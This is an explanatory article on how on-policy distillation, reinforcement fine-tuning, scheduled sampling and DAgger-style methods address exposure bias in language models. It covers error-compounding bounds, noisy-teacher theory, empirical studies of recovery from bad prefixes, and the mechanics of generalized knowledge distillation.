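# On-policy distillation and reinforcement fine-tuning as remedies for distribution shift in language models

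## What changes when a language model continues its own text?

On-policy distillation and reinforcement fine-tuning are two families of methods that train a language model on text it has just written. In on-policy distillation, a second model, usually a stronger one, grades that text token by token. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the text receives a reward, often based only on an automatic check of the final answer. The more common way to adapt a language model is to train it to imitate a fixed collection of good examples. The model then learns to continue text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and those it receives in use.

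### Prediction, sampling and imitation

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The text it takes in consists of the prompt $x$ and whatever tokens the output already contains, written $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Together they form the prefix. Multiplying the probabilities along an output of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole output:

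$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. To write, the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and starts again from the longer prefix until it draws a token that marks the end. The finished output is a rollout. A temperature setting controls how much chance enters: near zero the model always takes its most probable token, and at 1 it draws in proportion to its probabilities.

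Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers. It raises the probability of each answer by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different.

Distillation replaces or supplements the human examples with a teacher, a model whose behaviour a student model is to copy. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out two forms of it for machine translation. In the word-level form, the student walks through an existing translation and at each position matches the teacher's probabilities $q$ over the whole vocabulary $V$:

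$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the sequence-level form, the teacher translates the source sentences and the student does ordinary SFT on the translations. Kim and Rush wanted this form because a wrong word can lead to errors in the words after it, which purely local matching doesn't account for. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000 and ran ten times faster.

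The two forms of distillation give the student different amounts of information about the teacher's distribution. A teacher-written sentence is one sample from a distribution over a vast number of possible sentences. For German to English, the translation found by the narrowest search held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Word-level matching gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, but only at the positions in one given text.

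Training on teacher-written text is still standard. DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 samples curated with its large model R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

### The prefix as a state

Terms from imitation learning, in which a robot or driving program learns from an expert's demonstrations, also fit a language model continuing its own text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prefix as the state and the next token as the action taken in that state. In text, the next state is just the current prefix plus the chosen token. Every choice therefore sets the conditions for all later choices, and changing the model changes which prefixes it will encounter.

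Suppose the training data answers the question "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" with "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11". SFT teaches the model what follows "2 × 3 = 6, and". If the model instead starts its own answer with "5 + 2 = 7, and", it should correct the mistake, but no example in the data begins this way, so training hasn't shown it how. Word-level distillation on the same worked answer has the same problem. The teacher may be able to recover from "5 + 2 = 7", but the model can't learn this from it because the teacher only predicts the next word at each point in the worked answer.

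The average loss on fixed text weights each prefix by how often it occurs in that text, whereas average performance in use weights it by how often the model produces it. A low loss is therefore evidence of good performance in use only to the extent that the two sets of prefixes overlap.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that an early mistake can lead a model into contexts that were absent from its training, where further mistakes accumulate. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this problem exposure bias because the model is exposed only to the data during training, not to its own predictions.

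Bengio and colleagues tried to fix this directly by replacing some of the true previous tokens with the model's own during training, and doing so more often as training went on. The target was still the next word of the reference text. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the problem with this. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the fifth word of the reference is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". Putting the model's own text into the prefix is of limited use unless the training target is also a suitable continuation of that text.

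The method improved image captions, raising the BLEU-4 score (overlap with human captions) from 28.8 to 30.6. But when Bengio and colleagues inserted random words from the vocabulary instead, the score still reached 29.2, so a small part of the gain did not depend on exposure to the model's own mistakes. On a parsing task with little training data, they said they could not tell whether the improvement came from repairing the mismatch or from less overfitting. When they trained only on the model's own tokens from the start, the caption score fell to 11.2.

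### A hundred tokens at one per cent

To see how much harm the mismatch could do, suppose a model writes 100 tokens, with an independent 1% chance of a new error at each.

If it recovers at once, an error spoils only the token it falls on, and on average 1 token in the 100 is wrong. Now suppose that it never recovers, so that everything from the first error onwards is spoilt. Token $t$ then escapes only if the first $t$ tokens are all free of error, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of spoilt tokens is

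$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1 - 0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37.$$

The same error rate yields 1 bad token or 37, depending only on what the model does after an error. In an intermediate case, where each error spoils ten consecutive tokens (including its own) and the model then recovers, the total is about 9.

The chance that all 100 tokens are correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, which is a different quantity from the expected number of spoilt tokens, also about 37. Critics of language models have used the 37% figure to argue that long outputs are bound to fail. The two numbers nearly agree only because the output length, 100, is the inverse of the 1% error rate. At 200 tokens, the chance of a flawless output is 13%, while the expected number of spoilt tokens without recovery is 114. Imitation-learning theory has formal bounds on this kind of growth.

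Neither extreme describes a real model. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption of a uniform 1% error rate. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and argue that most of the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. Their criticism of the doom argument seems right, but their replacement, which uses one error rate for key tokens and another for the rest, combines other people's findings, and they have not fitted it to data.

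Experiments disagree about how well language models recover from bad prefixes. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes a model that continued fairly well even from 100-word openings with the words shuffled, though the quality was judged informally. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the opposite on a stricter task. Their models kept a running sum over many turns, and the researchers planted wrong totals in the history. The more wrong totals the history held, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, right or wrong. Increasing model size did not reduce the effect, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. A bad prefix probably does less harm to fluent prose than to arithmetic. The harm caused by a mismatch between the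 prefixes in training and in use therefore has to be measured separately from the mismatch itself.

### Whose text, and what grades it

Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions), and off-policy when the outputs come from another source, such as people, a teacher model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from whether training is offline or online, which depends on whether the data are fixed in advance or keep arriving. For example, a developer who collects new solutions from a teacher model every day is training online but off-policy.

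Generating text is slow, so developers like to reuse text from earlier versions of the student. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this text becomes outdated as the student changes. Having the teacher score it again updates the scores, but the prefixes still come from an earlier version of the student.

On-policy text comes without a right answer attached, so something has to grade it. Reinforcement learning uses a number, the reward $r(x, y)$, and looks for parameters that make its average over the model's own outputs as high as possible:

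$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right].$$

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's answers with rules that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code, and also checked the format. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes the usual formal setup, in which every token gets zero reward except the last, whose reward depends on the final answer and often indicates only whether it is right or wrong.

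All this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Ranzato and colleagues, who used translation and summary scores as rewards in 2015, noted that a model picking words at random would almost never produce a good sentence, because it would have about 10,000 words to choose from at each of 10 to 30 positions. So they started with ordinary supervised training and gradually moved to training the model on its own outputs.

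On-policy distillation grades the same kind of text with a teacher's probabilities. The student writes the text, and at each prefix it is trained towards the teacher's prediction of what comes next. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Imitating a fixed set of teacher outputs is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. In the arithmetic example, a reward marks 21 as wrong without showing whether the order of operations or the multiplication was at fault. A competent teacher would assign a low probability to "5 + 2", but a high probability to "21" after "7 × 3".

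### Three changes at once

Moving from one of these methods to another can alter who wrote the text, what scores it, and how densely the scores fall.

| Method | Who wrote the text | What scores it | How densely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | people | the next token of the same answer | every token |
| Sequence-level distillation | the teacher | the next token of the same answer | every token |
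| Word-level distillation on fixed text | people or the teacher | the teacher's probabilities | every token |
| Scheduled sampling | people and the model, mixed | the next token of the reference | every token |
| On-policy distillation | the student | the teacher's probabilities | every token |
| RLVR | the model in training | an automatic check | once per output |

The density of feedback varies more than the last column shows. A teacher can provide its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each prefix, or only for the token the student chose, as in the version that Thinking Machines ran. Both give denser feedback than a single score at the end, but the full set of probabilities also shows what the student should write instead.

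Between SFT on human answers and RLVR all three columns change, so comparing the two cannot show which change caused a difference in results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that, by DeepSeek's account, small models fine-tuned on R1's text did better than small models that DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. If only the mismatch mattered, we would expect the opposite, because reinforcement learning trained the models on their own prefixes. R1's text probably contained reasoning that the small models would seldom have produced themselves, and a reward cannot reinforce reasoning that never appears. The teacher's knowledge can therefore outweigh the harm from the mismatch.

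When a model improves after its developers switch from fixed examples to its own rollouts, part of the improvement may come from the change of text and part from the information that the teacher or the reward adds. The cleanest test keeps the teacher and the loss fixed and changes only who writes the training text. Generalized knowledge distillation, the method in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), allows this test because it has a setting for the share of text that the student writes. The test doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the teacher's feedback depends on the prefix it is given. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after a student's error, so changing who writes the text can also change how good the feedback is.

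## How far do early errors compound?

In the example of 100 tokens with a 1% error rate, the model spoilt an average of 1 token if it recovered from its errors and 37 if it didn't. Imitation-learning researchers had proved general bounds for both cases by the end of 2010, and people still cite those bounds as a reason to train a language model on its own text. But language models only partly meet the conditions of these bounds, and later theory under other conditions reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

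### The quadratic bound and the linear bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that copies an expert's demonstrations, and showed that its shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $\epsilon$ is the learner's average chance of choosing differently from the expert in the states the expert visits. Then

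$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $\pi^\star$ the expert. For a language model, each token is a step, and the expert is whoever or whatever wrote the training text.

The probability that the learner has departed from the expert by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$, the sum of its error probabilities over all $T$ steps. In the worst case, a departure incurs a loss of 1 at every step from then on, so each step adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected loss, for a total of at most $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% per token and no recovery, a 100-token output has 4.9 spoilt tokens on average and a 200-token output has 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of spoilt tokens.

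Quadratic growth doesn't require a learner that is lost for good. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The formula applies to a sequence drawn from two symbols, where one error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error reverses the effect. At a 1% error rate, it gives about 29 mistakes over 100 symbols.

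To get a better bound, Ross and colleagues measured the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. Call this rate $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$. Now suppose that the learner makes one wrong choice and the expert takes over for the rest of the task, and let $u$ be the most that this one choice can add to the total cost. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + u\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

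This follows from comparing several runs of the task. In the first, the expert does every step. In the second, the learner does the first step and the expert does the rest. In the third, the learner does the first two steps, and so on until the learner does everything. Each extra learner step adds at most $u$, and only when the learner's choice at that step differs from the expert's.

How fast errors compound depends on $u$, the recoverability constant. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total error grows only in proportion to length. If one wrong step can ruin all that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic bound returns. A small $u$ means only that the expert can recover, and the learner still has to learn this from the expert. For language models, Song and Zheng treat it as an open question whether the teacher is reliable on a student's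 prefixes and whether the student can learn from the teacher's feedback on them.

The two bounds also use different error rates. If a student errs on 0.1% of tokens when it follows its teacher's text, the quadratic bound is 10 spoilt tokens in 100. If it errs on 5% of tokens when it follows its own text, and $u$ is 2, the linear bound is also 10. In this example, the linear bound is lower only if training on the student's own text brings $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ below 5%.

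Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm to do this, called DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a first learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new learner on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the user keeps the learner that does best on validation. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor first learner doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues often got the best results without this, though. They proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one learner comes within $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant of the expert's performance, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any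 single policy of the learner's type could have achieved on all the states collected. If the learner is too simple to follow the expert's advice in those states, $\epsilon_N$ stays high however long it trains. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which, taken literally, rules out neural networks.

On-policy distillation keeps steps 2 and 3, with a teacher model as the expert. In its strict form, it trains only on text generated by the current student and discards text from earlier rounds.

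Both bounds allow for a loss at every step. In a maths problem with one check at the end, a failed output loses only one point, however many of its tokens are wrong. The worst-case argument for pure imitation then gives $T\epsilon$, the chance of an error anywhere in the output. The constant $u$ becomes the drop in the teacher's chance of success when the student adds one bad token. If the student has written "5 + 2 = 7, and", the teacher can still continue by saying that the multiplication comes first, so $u$ is small. If the student has written "The answer is 21" and stopped, no teacher can help, and $u$ is 1. So where only the final answer counts, the linear bound is $u$ times the bound for pure imitation, and the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$ does not apply.

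### Counting whole outputs

These bounds take the learner's error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how good a learner becomes after a given number of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning is the field's name for imitating fixed demonstrations, and they analysed it with log loss, the same loss that SFT uses. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, they proved that

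$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ stands for expected total reward instead of cost, $R$ for the most that the reward can add up to, $n$ for the number of complete demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ for the number of different policies the learner could have ended up with. The length of the task does not appear.

The proof works because it counts outputs that contain a disagreement between student and teacher, instead of counting individual tokens. The two have written the same prefix until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is writing, and demonstrations by the teacher are enough to estimate it. Training with log loss reduces this chance at a rate of about $1/n$. Foster and colleagues then assume that any disagreement loses the entire reward $R$. The guarantee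 therefore holds even if the student never recovers from its first mistake, because outputs with any mistake become rare.

The older bound remains true, but $\epsilon$ shrinks as outputs get longer. Suppose a student departs from its teacher in 1% of outputs, at a single token in each. With 100-token outputs, $\epsilon$ is 0.01% and the quadratic bound allows an average of 1 spoilt token per output, or 1% of the text. With 1,000-token outputs, $\epsilon$ is 0.001% and the bound allows 10, which is still 1%. A longer demonstration contains more examples of what to do, which can make up for the extra opportunities to go wrong.

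It makes up for them only if the total reward stays fixed as the task gets longer and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If it has to learn a separate rule for each position, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and length matters again. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

Learning is slower when the expert chooses at random among several good continuations. The shortfall then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a fixed total reward, the bound still doesn't depend on length. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues proved that for some problems asking the expert online doesn't help.

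The assumption most likely to fail in distillation is realizability, which requires that the student be able to reproduce the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues note that if even the best available student must disagree with the expert on some fraction of steps, plain imitation can lose up to $R$ times $T$ times that fraction, so the loss can again grow with length. They also give a bound without the factor $T$, but it requires the student to be close to the expert over whole outputs, and small differences at every token can add up to a large one over a thousand tokens.

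They constructed a two-step problem in which an online learner has a large advantage for a related reason. The expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a bad first move is easy to correct. A learner restricted to demonstrations has to master the hard move, while one that can query the expert after its own mistakes can get the first move wrong and learn the correction. A small student may be in this position if it can't match its teacher's reasoning but can learn to fix its own mistakes. They call the example "somewhat contrived", and the advantage in it doesn't depend on length.

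Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with tasks of 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall stayed flat or shrank as the task grew. In the experiment closest to language, however, a small GPT-2 model learned to complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and with the number of demonstrations held fixed, it did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks being more complex, and show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also rose with length. That is consistent with their theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. Many reasoning tasks also get harder with length, so a guarantee that holds difficulty fixed may not help much with them.

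### A teacher that makes mistakes

If imitation from fixed text is as good as the theorem suggests, it is odd that on-policy distillation so often beats SFT. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a group that includes Block, propose that the teacher's own mistakes explain the difference. In their model, a clean expert $\pi^\star$ would do well, but the learner has access only to

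$$\pi^\star_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star + \eta\,\nu,$$

which replaces the expert's choice by a draw from a noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$ at each step. The learner has to match the clean expert.

When such a teacher writes a demonstration, a noisy token becomes part of the prefix and can lead to text that the clean expert would never have written. The chance that $T$ tokens contain no noise is $(1-\eta)^T$. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. At 1% noise, the factor is 2.8 for 100 tokens and about 24,000 for 1,000 tokens.

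When the student writes the text and the teacher only labels it, a noisy label affects one position and doesn't change the prefix. The student can average out such labels over many outputs. If the noise is known, Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of student outputs that grows with $T^2$, where $T is the output length, instead of exponentially. They prove that some growth with $T$ is unavoidable in the worst case. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is moderate and spread thinly over many tokens, a second algorithm needs no knowledge of the noise and has a guarantee that does not depend on length.

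Sriraman and colleagues' experiments support the advantage of labelling student text, with one exception. In the first task, the student added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests it would. With 20% noise, SFT learned nothing after more than a million queries to the teacher. The exception is that standard on-policy distillation learned nothing either. Only Sriraman and colleagues' own variants, in which the student writes its most probable token each time instead of sampling at random, learned the task, and they reached perfect accuracy.

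The standard method probably failed because of how the experiment added noise to the teacher. After one error in the text, the noisy teacher produced only random tokens, so it could not recover. A student that samples at random often makes an early error, and every label after that error is worthless. A student that writes its most probable tokens makes fewer errors and gets more usable labels. In DAgger's terms, the experiment violates the recoverability condition, and on-policy training then needs prefixes with few errors.

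In the second task, school mathematics, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 270 million. When the teacher sampled at temperature 1, it solved 59.89% of the test problems, and every on-policy method clearly beat SFT. The theorem in favour of SFT didn't apply because the student was much smaller than the teacher. At temperature 4, the teacher solved none of the problems, and the student learned anything with only one method, a greedy variant with reverse KL.

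Language models meet some of these theorems' assumptions better than others. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and a reward for the final answer has a fixed maximum. A student much smaller than its teacher probably can't reproduce it, so the guarantee for plain imitation doesn't cover a very common use of distillation. But on-policy distillation also beats SFT when teacher and student share an architecture, and Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noisy teacher explains those cases.

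Noise is a plausible explanation, though the exponential factor seems unlikely to matter in ordinary practice. The factor $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ is one over the share of demonstrations that contain no errors, and a teacher that solves 60% of the problems still supplies plenty of good ones. Where an automatic check exists, developers can also discard wrong answers before SFT. Text is rarely the worst case, because a slip at token 50 doesn't usually make the next 950 tokens useless as examples. On this theory, length should hurt SFT most when the student is too small to imitate its teacher, or when the teacher is poor and nobody filters its text.

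### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

When Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling in 2015, they had only reference texts and no expert to query. To mix the model's own tokens into the prefixes, they flipped a coin before each prediction, keeping the true previous token with probability $p$ and otherwise using the model's own. For captions and parsing, they used $p_i = k/(k + \exp(i/k))$ at the $i$-th batch of training, where the constant $k$ controls how fast $p$ falls. Under this schedule, $p$ stays high at first, then drops and levels off near zero. Flipping the coin once per sentence instead of once per token gave captions about as poor as training on the model's own tokens from the start. They thought this was most probably because early errors then continued through the whole sentence.

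The method resembles DAgger with the expert taking a shrinking share of the actions, but it lacks step 3, since the target never changes to fit what the model has written. It still improved captions and raised the parsing score (F1, out of 100) from 86.54 to 88.08, and it was part of the entry that won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the scheduled sampling objective is minimized by the wrong distribution. Suppose the data contain only "black cat" and "white dog", equally often. If the first word is always sampled from the model during training, that word is independent of the reference sentence that supplies the second. After either first word, the target is "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. The model minimizes its loss by ignoring the first word, so half of its outputs are "black dog" or "white cat".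 With an even mix of true and sampled first words, it learns to write "cat" after "black" three times in four, and a quarter of its outputs are still wrong. These are the exact minima of the training objective, so more data doesn't help, and statisticians call such a method inconsistent.

A model that ignores its prefix becomes robust to mistakes in it, which may account for some of the measured improvement. Huszár guessed that training had stopped before it reached the bad optimum. In captioning, the image also determines much of the content regardless of the preceding words, which may have limited the harm.

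Huszár also questioned whether compounding errors explain poor samples. Ordinary training on fixed text penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to text that occurs in the data, but only lightly for producing text that doesn't. A model that cannot fit the data exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely and sometimes write nonsense, even if its prefixes are perfect. This means poor samples alone are not evidence that errors have compounded. He proposed reversing the direction of the divergence that training minimises, an idea later used in distillation.

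### Measuring the damage in real text

He, Zhang and colleagues tested the claim more directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), which also circulated as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the source of the shuffled openings mentioned earlier. They reasoned that if a model's own prefixes do damage, replacing them with human ones should improve what it writes next, and the improvement should grow with prefix length. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, let it continue from both kinds of prefix, and divided the quality score of the continuations after human text by the score after its own text, so a ratio of 1 means the model's own prefixes did no harm.

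With prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio for BLEU lay between 0.998 and 1.003, with no upward trend, and the ratios for the other quality and diversity scores were no higher than 1.008. The measure does respond to damage, because human prefixes with shuffled words gave ratios that rose from 1.059 at 20 words to 1.102 at 60. In tests that varied the distance between the shuffled words and the scored text, He and colleagues report that the model recovered. They concluded that a mismatch exists, but that its effect is small and does not build up.

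Three years later, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using an analysis based on imitation learning. They report that errors accumulate during generation, that this makes the text worse, and that perplexity does not capture the effect. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's fit, is calculated from the model's average loss on fixed text, so it does not measure how well the model continues text it has generated itself.

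Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each group measured. He and colleagues scored around 10 or 20 words of new text by comparing them with human text in general. As they acknowledge, this score doesn't measure whether the new text fits the prefix. One of their samples continues an article about an air marshal with British honours, and has him flying "both jet aircraft and Mitsubishi A6M Zero fighters" (the Zero was a Japanese fighter). The sentence is fluent and would lose little on their score. Their second measure does account for the prefix, but it requires the true probabilities of the data, so they first applied it in a synthetic setting where another model supplied the data. Arora and colleagues looked for errors that build up along the output, as the quadratic bound describes. Both groups can be right, because a model can keep writing good English while it drifts away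 from its subject or contradicts itself.

He and colleagues' prefixes were also short. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and a wrong intermediate result can affect every later step that uses it. Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to this one and found that models add less reliably when the history contains wrong totals. Their finding concerns $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ more than $u$, because the wrong totals led to new mistakes in later additions. One could not have predicted this from a constant 1% error rate or from the ratios near 1 in Wikipedia text. But a model in ordinary use may produce fewer wrong totals than Sinha and colleagues planted, or different ones. Experiments on self-correction come closer to ordinary use because they compare how well a model corrects its own first attempts with how well it corrects another model's.

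## How does generalized knowledge distillation work?

DAgger needs an expert that can advise the learner in any state it reaches. No person could do this for every token a language model writes, but another language model can, because it can compute next-token probabilities at every position in a single pass over the finished text. Agarwal and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to compress large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. They called their method generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) because it includes several earlier forms of distillation as special cases.

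### One training step

GKD starts from a teacher, a student, a set of prompts and, for most settings, a finished output for each prompt. The developer picks a divergence $D$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and a student-data fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is at most $\lambda$, take a batch of prompts and let the student write an output for each, at temperature 1. Otherwise, take a batch of prompts together with their outputs from the fixed dataset.
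3. Run teacher and student over each output and compare their next-token probabilities at every position.
4. Adjust the student to reduce the average divergence, and leave the teacher as it is.

Generalized knowledge distillation is word-level distillation on fixed text when $\lambda = 0$ and on-policy distillation when $\lambda = 1$. For values in between, each batch consists entirely of either fixed text or the model's own output, whereas scheduled sampling mixed the model's words with the reference's within a single sentence.

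For one output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Because of the division by $T$, a token in a 300-token solution counts for a tenth as much as a token in a 30-token one. The full objective is

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

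Suppose the student begins its answer to "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" with "5 + 2 = 7, and", and only two tokens could come next: "wait", which opens a correction, and "7", which leads to 7 × 3 = 21. The teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The forward KL loss at this position is $0.9\log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.8) \approx 1.15$. The update changes each token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities, so it raises the score of "wait" and lowers the score of "7" by the same amount.

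Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling doesn't apply here, because a GKD teacher predicts what should follow the word the student wrote. A student that matched the teacher at every prefix would have zero loss under any $\lambda$ and any divergence. But a student a tenth of the teacher's size usually can't match it everywhere, so both settings matter. $\lambda$ determines the prefixes on which the student has to match best, and the divergence determines which mismatches increase the loss most.

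### Between forward and reverse KL

Besides the two KL divergences, Agarwal and colleagues tried a family that lies between them, the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\beta(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \beta q + (1-\beta)\pi_\theta.$$

JSD compares the teacher and the student each with a mixture $m$ of the two. When $\beta$ is near 0, its gradients behave like those of forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher makes likely. When $\beta$ is near 1, they behave like those of reverse KL, which penalises the student for favouring outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. KL divergence has no upper limit, while JSD never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. In the example above, reverse KL is 1.36 and JSD with $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.28.

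The best divergence depended on the task. In translation, the JSD variants did better than forward or reverse KL, though the gap was smaller with a larger student. Forward KL did well on school maths, while reverse KL did much better than forward KL at general instruction-following. In summarization, the choice of divergence hardly mattered when the student always took its most probable token. At temperature 1, reverse KL and JSD with $\beta = 0.9$ gave better but less varied summaries.

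### The part of the gradient that GKD leaves out

The student's parameters affect the on-policy loss in two ways. They set its probabilities at each prefix, and they also determine which outputs it writes and so which prefixes occur. The full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

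GKD uses only the first term, treating the rollouts as ordinary training data, much as DAgger treats the states it has collected. The second term would make whole outputs less probable when the student and teacher disagree on them, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the negative divergence as the reward. Such updates tend to be noisy because a single number weights every token in an output. Agarwal and colleagues say that leaving out the second term makes training stable and saves computation.

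Omitting this term changes what the student learns. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often to solve a problem, but the student can carry out only one of them. GKD trains the student to start on each method half the time and then continue as well as it can. The missing term would move the student towards the method it can finish, though its mix of methods would then match the teacher's less closely. Song and Zheng contrast GKD's matching of next-token distributions with MiniLLM, a method from the same year that optimizes over whole sequences.

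### Why the student needs fine-tuning first

At $\lambda = 1$, the student trains only on text it has generated. If that text is gibberish, the teacher's predictions for continuing it are of little use. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the student's outputs are already good enough for the teacher to give useful feedback, and they started every experiment with students that had undergone SFT. For summarisation, the smallest student received 100,000 steps of SFT and the teacher received 8,000.

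Some of these difficulties can remain after SFT. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, notes that a student much weaker than its teacher may be unable to approximate it, which can make optimization unstable.

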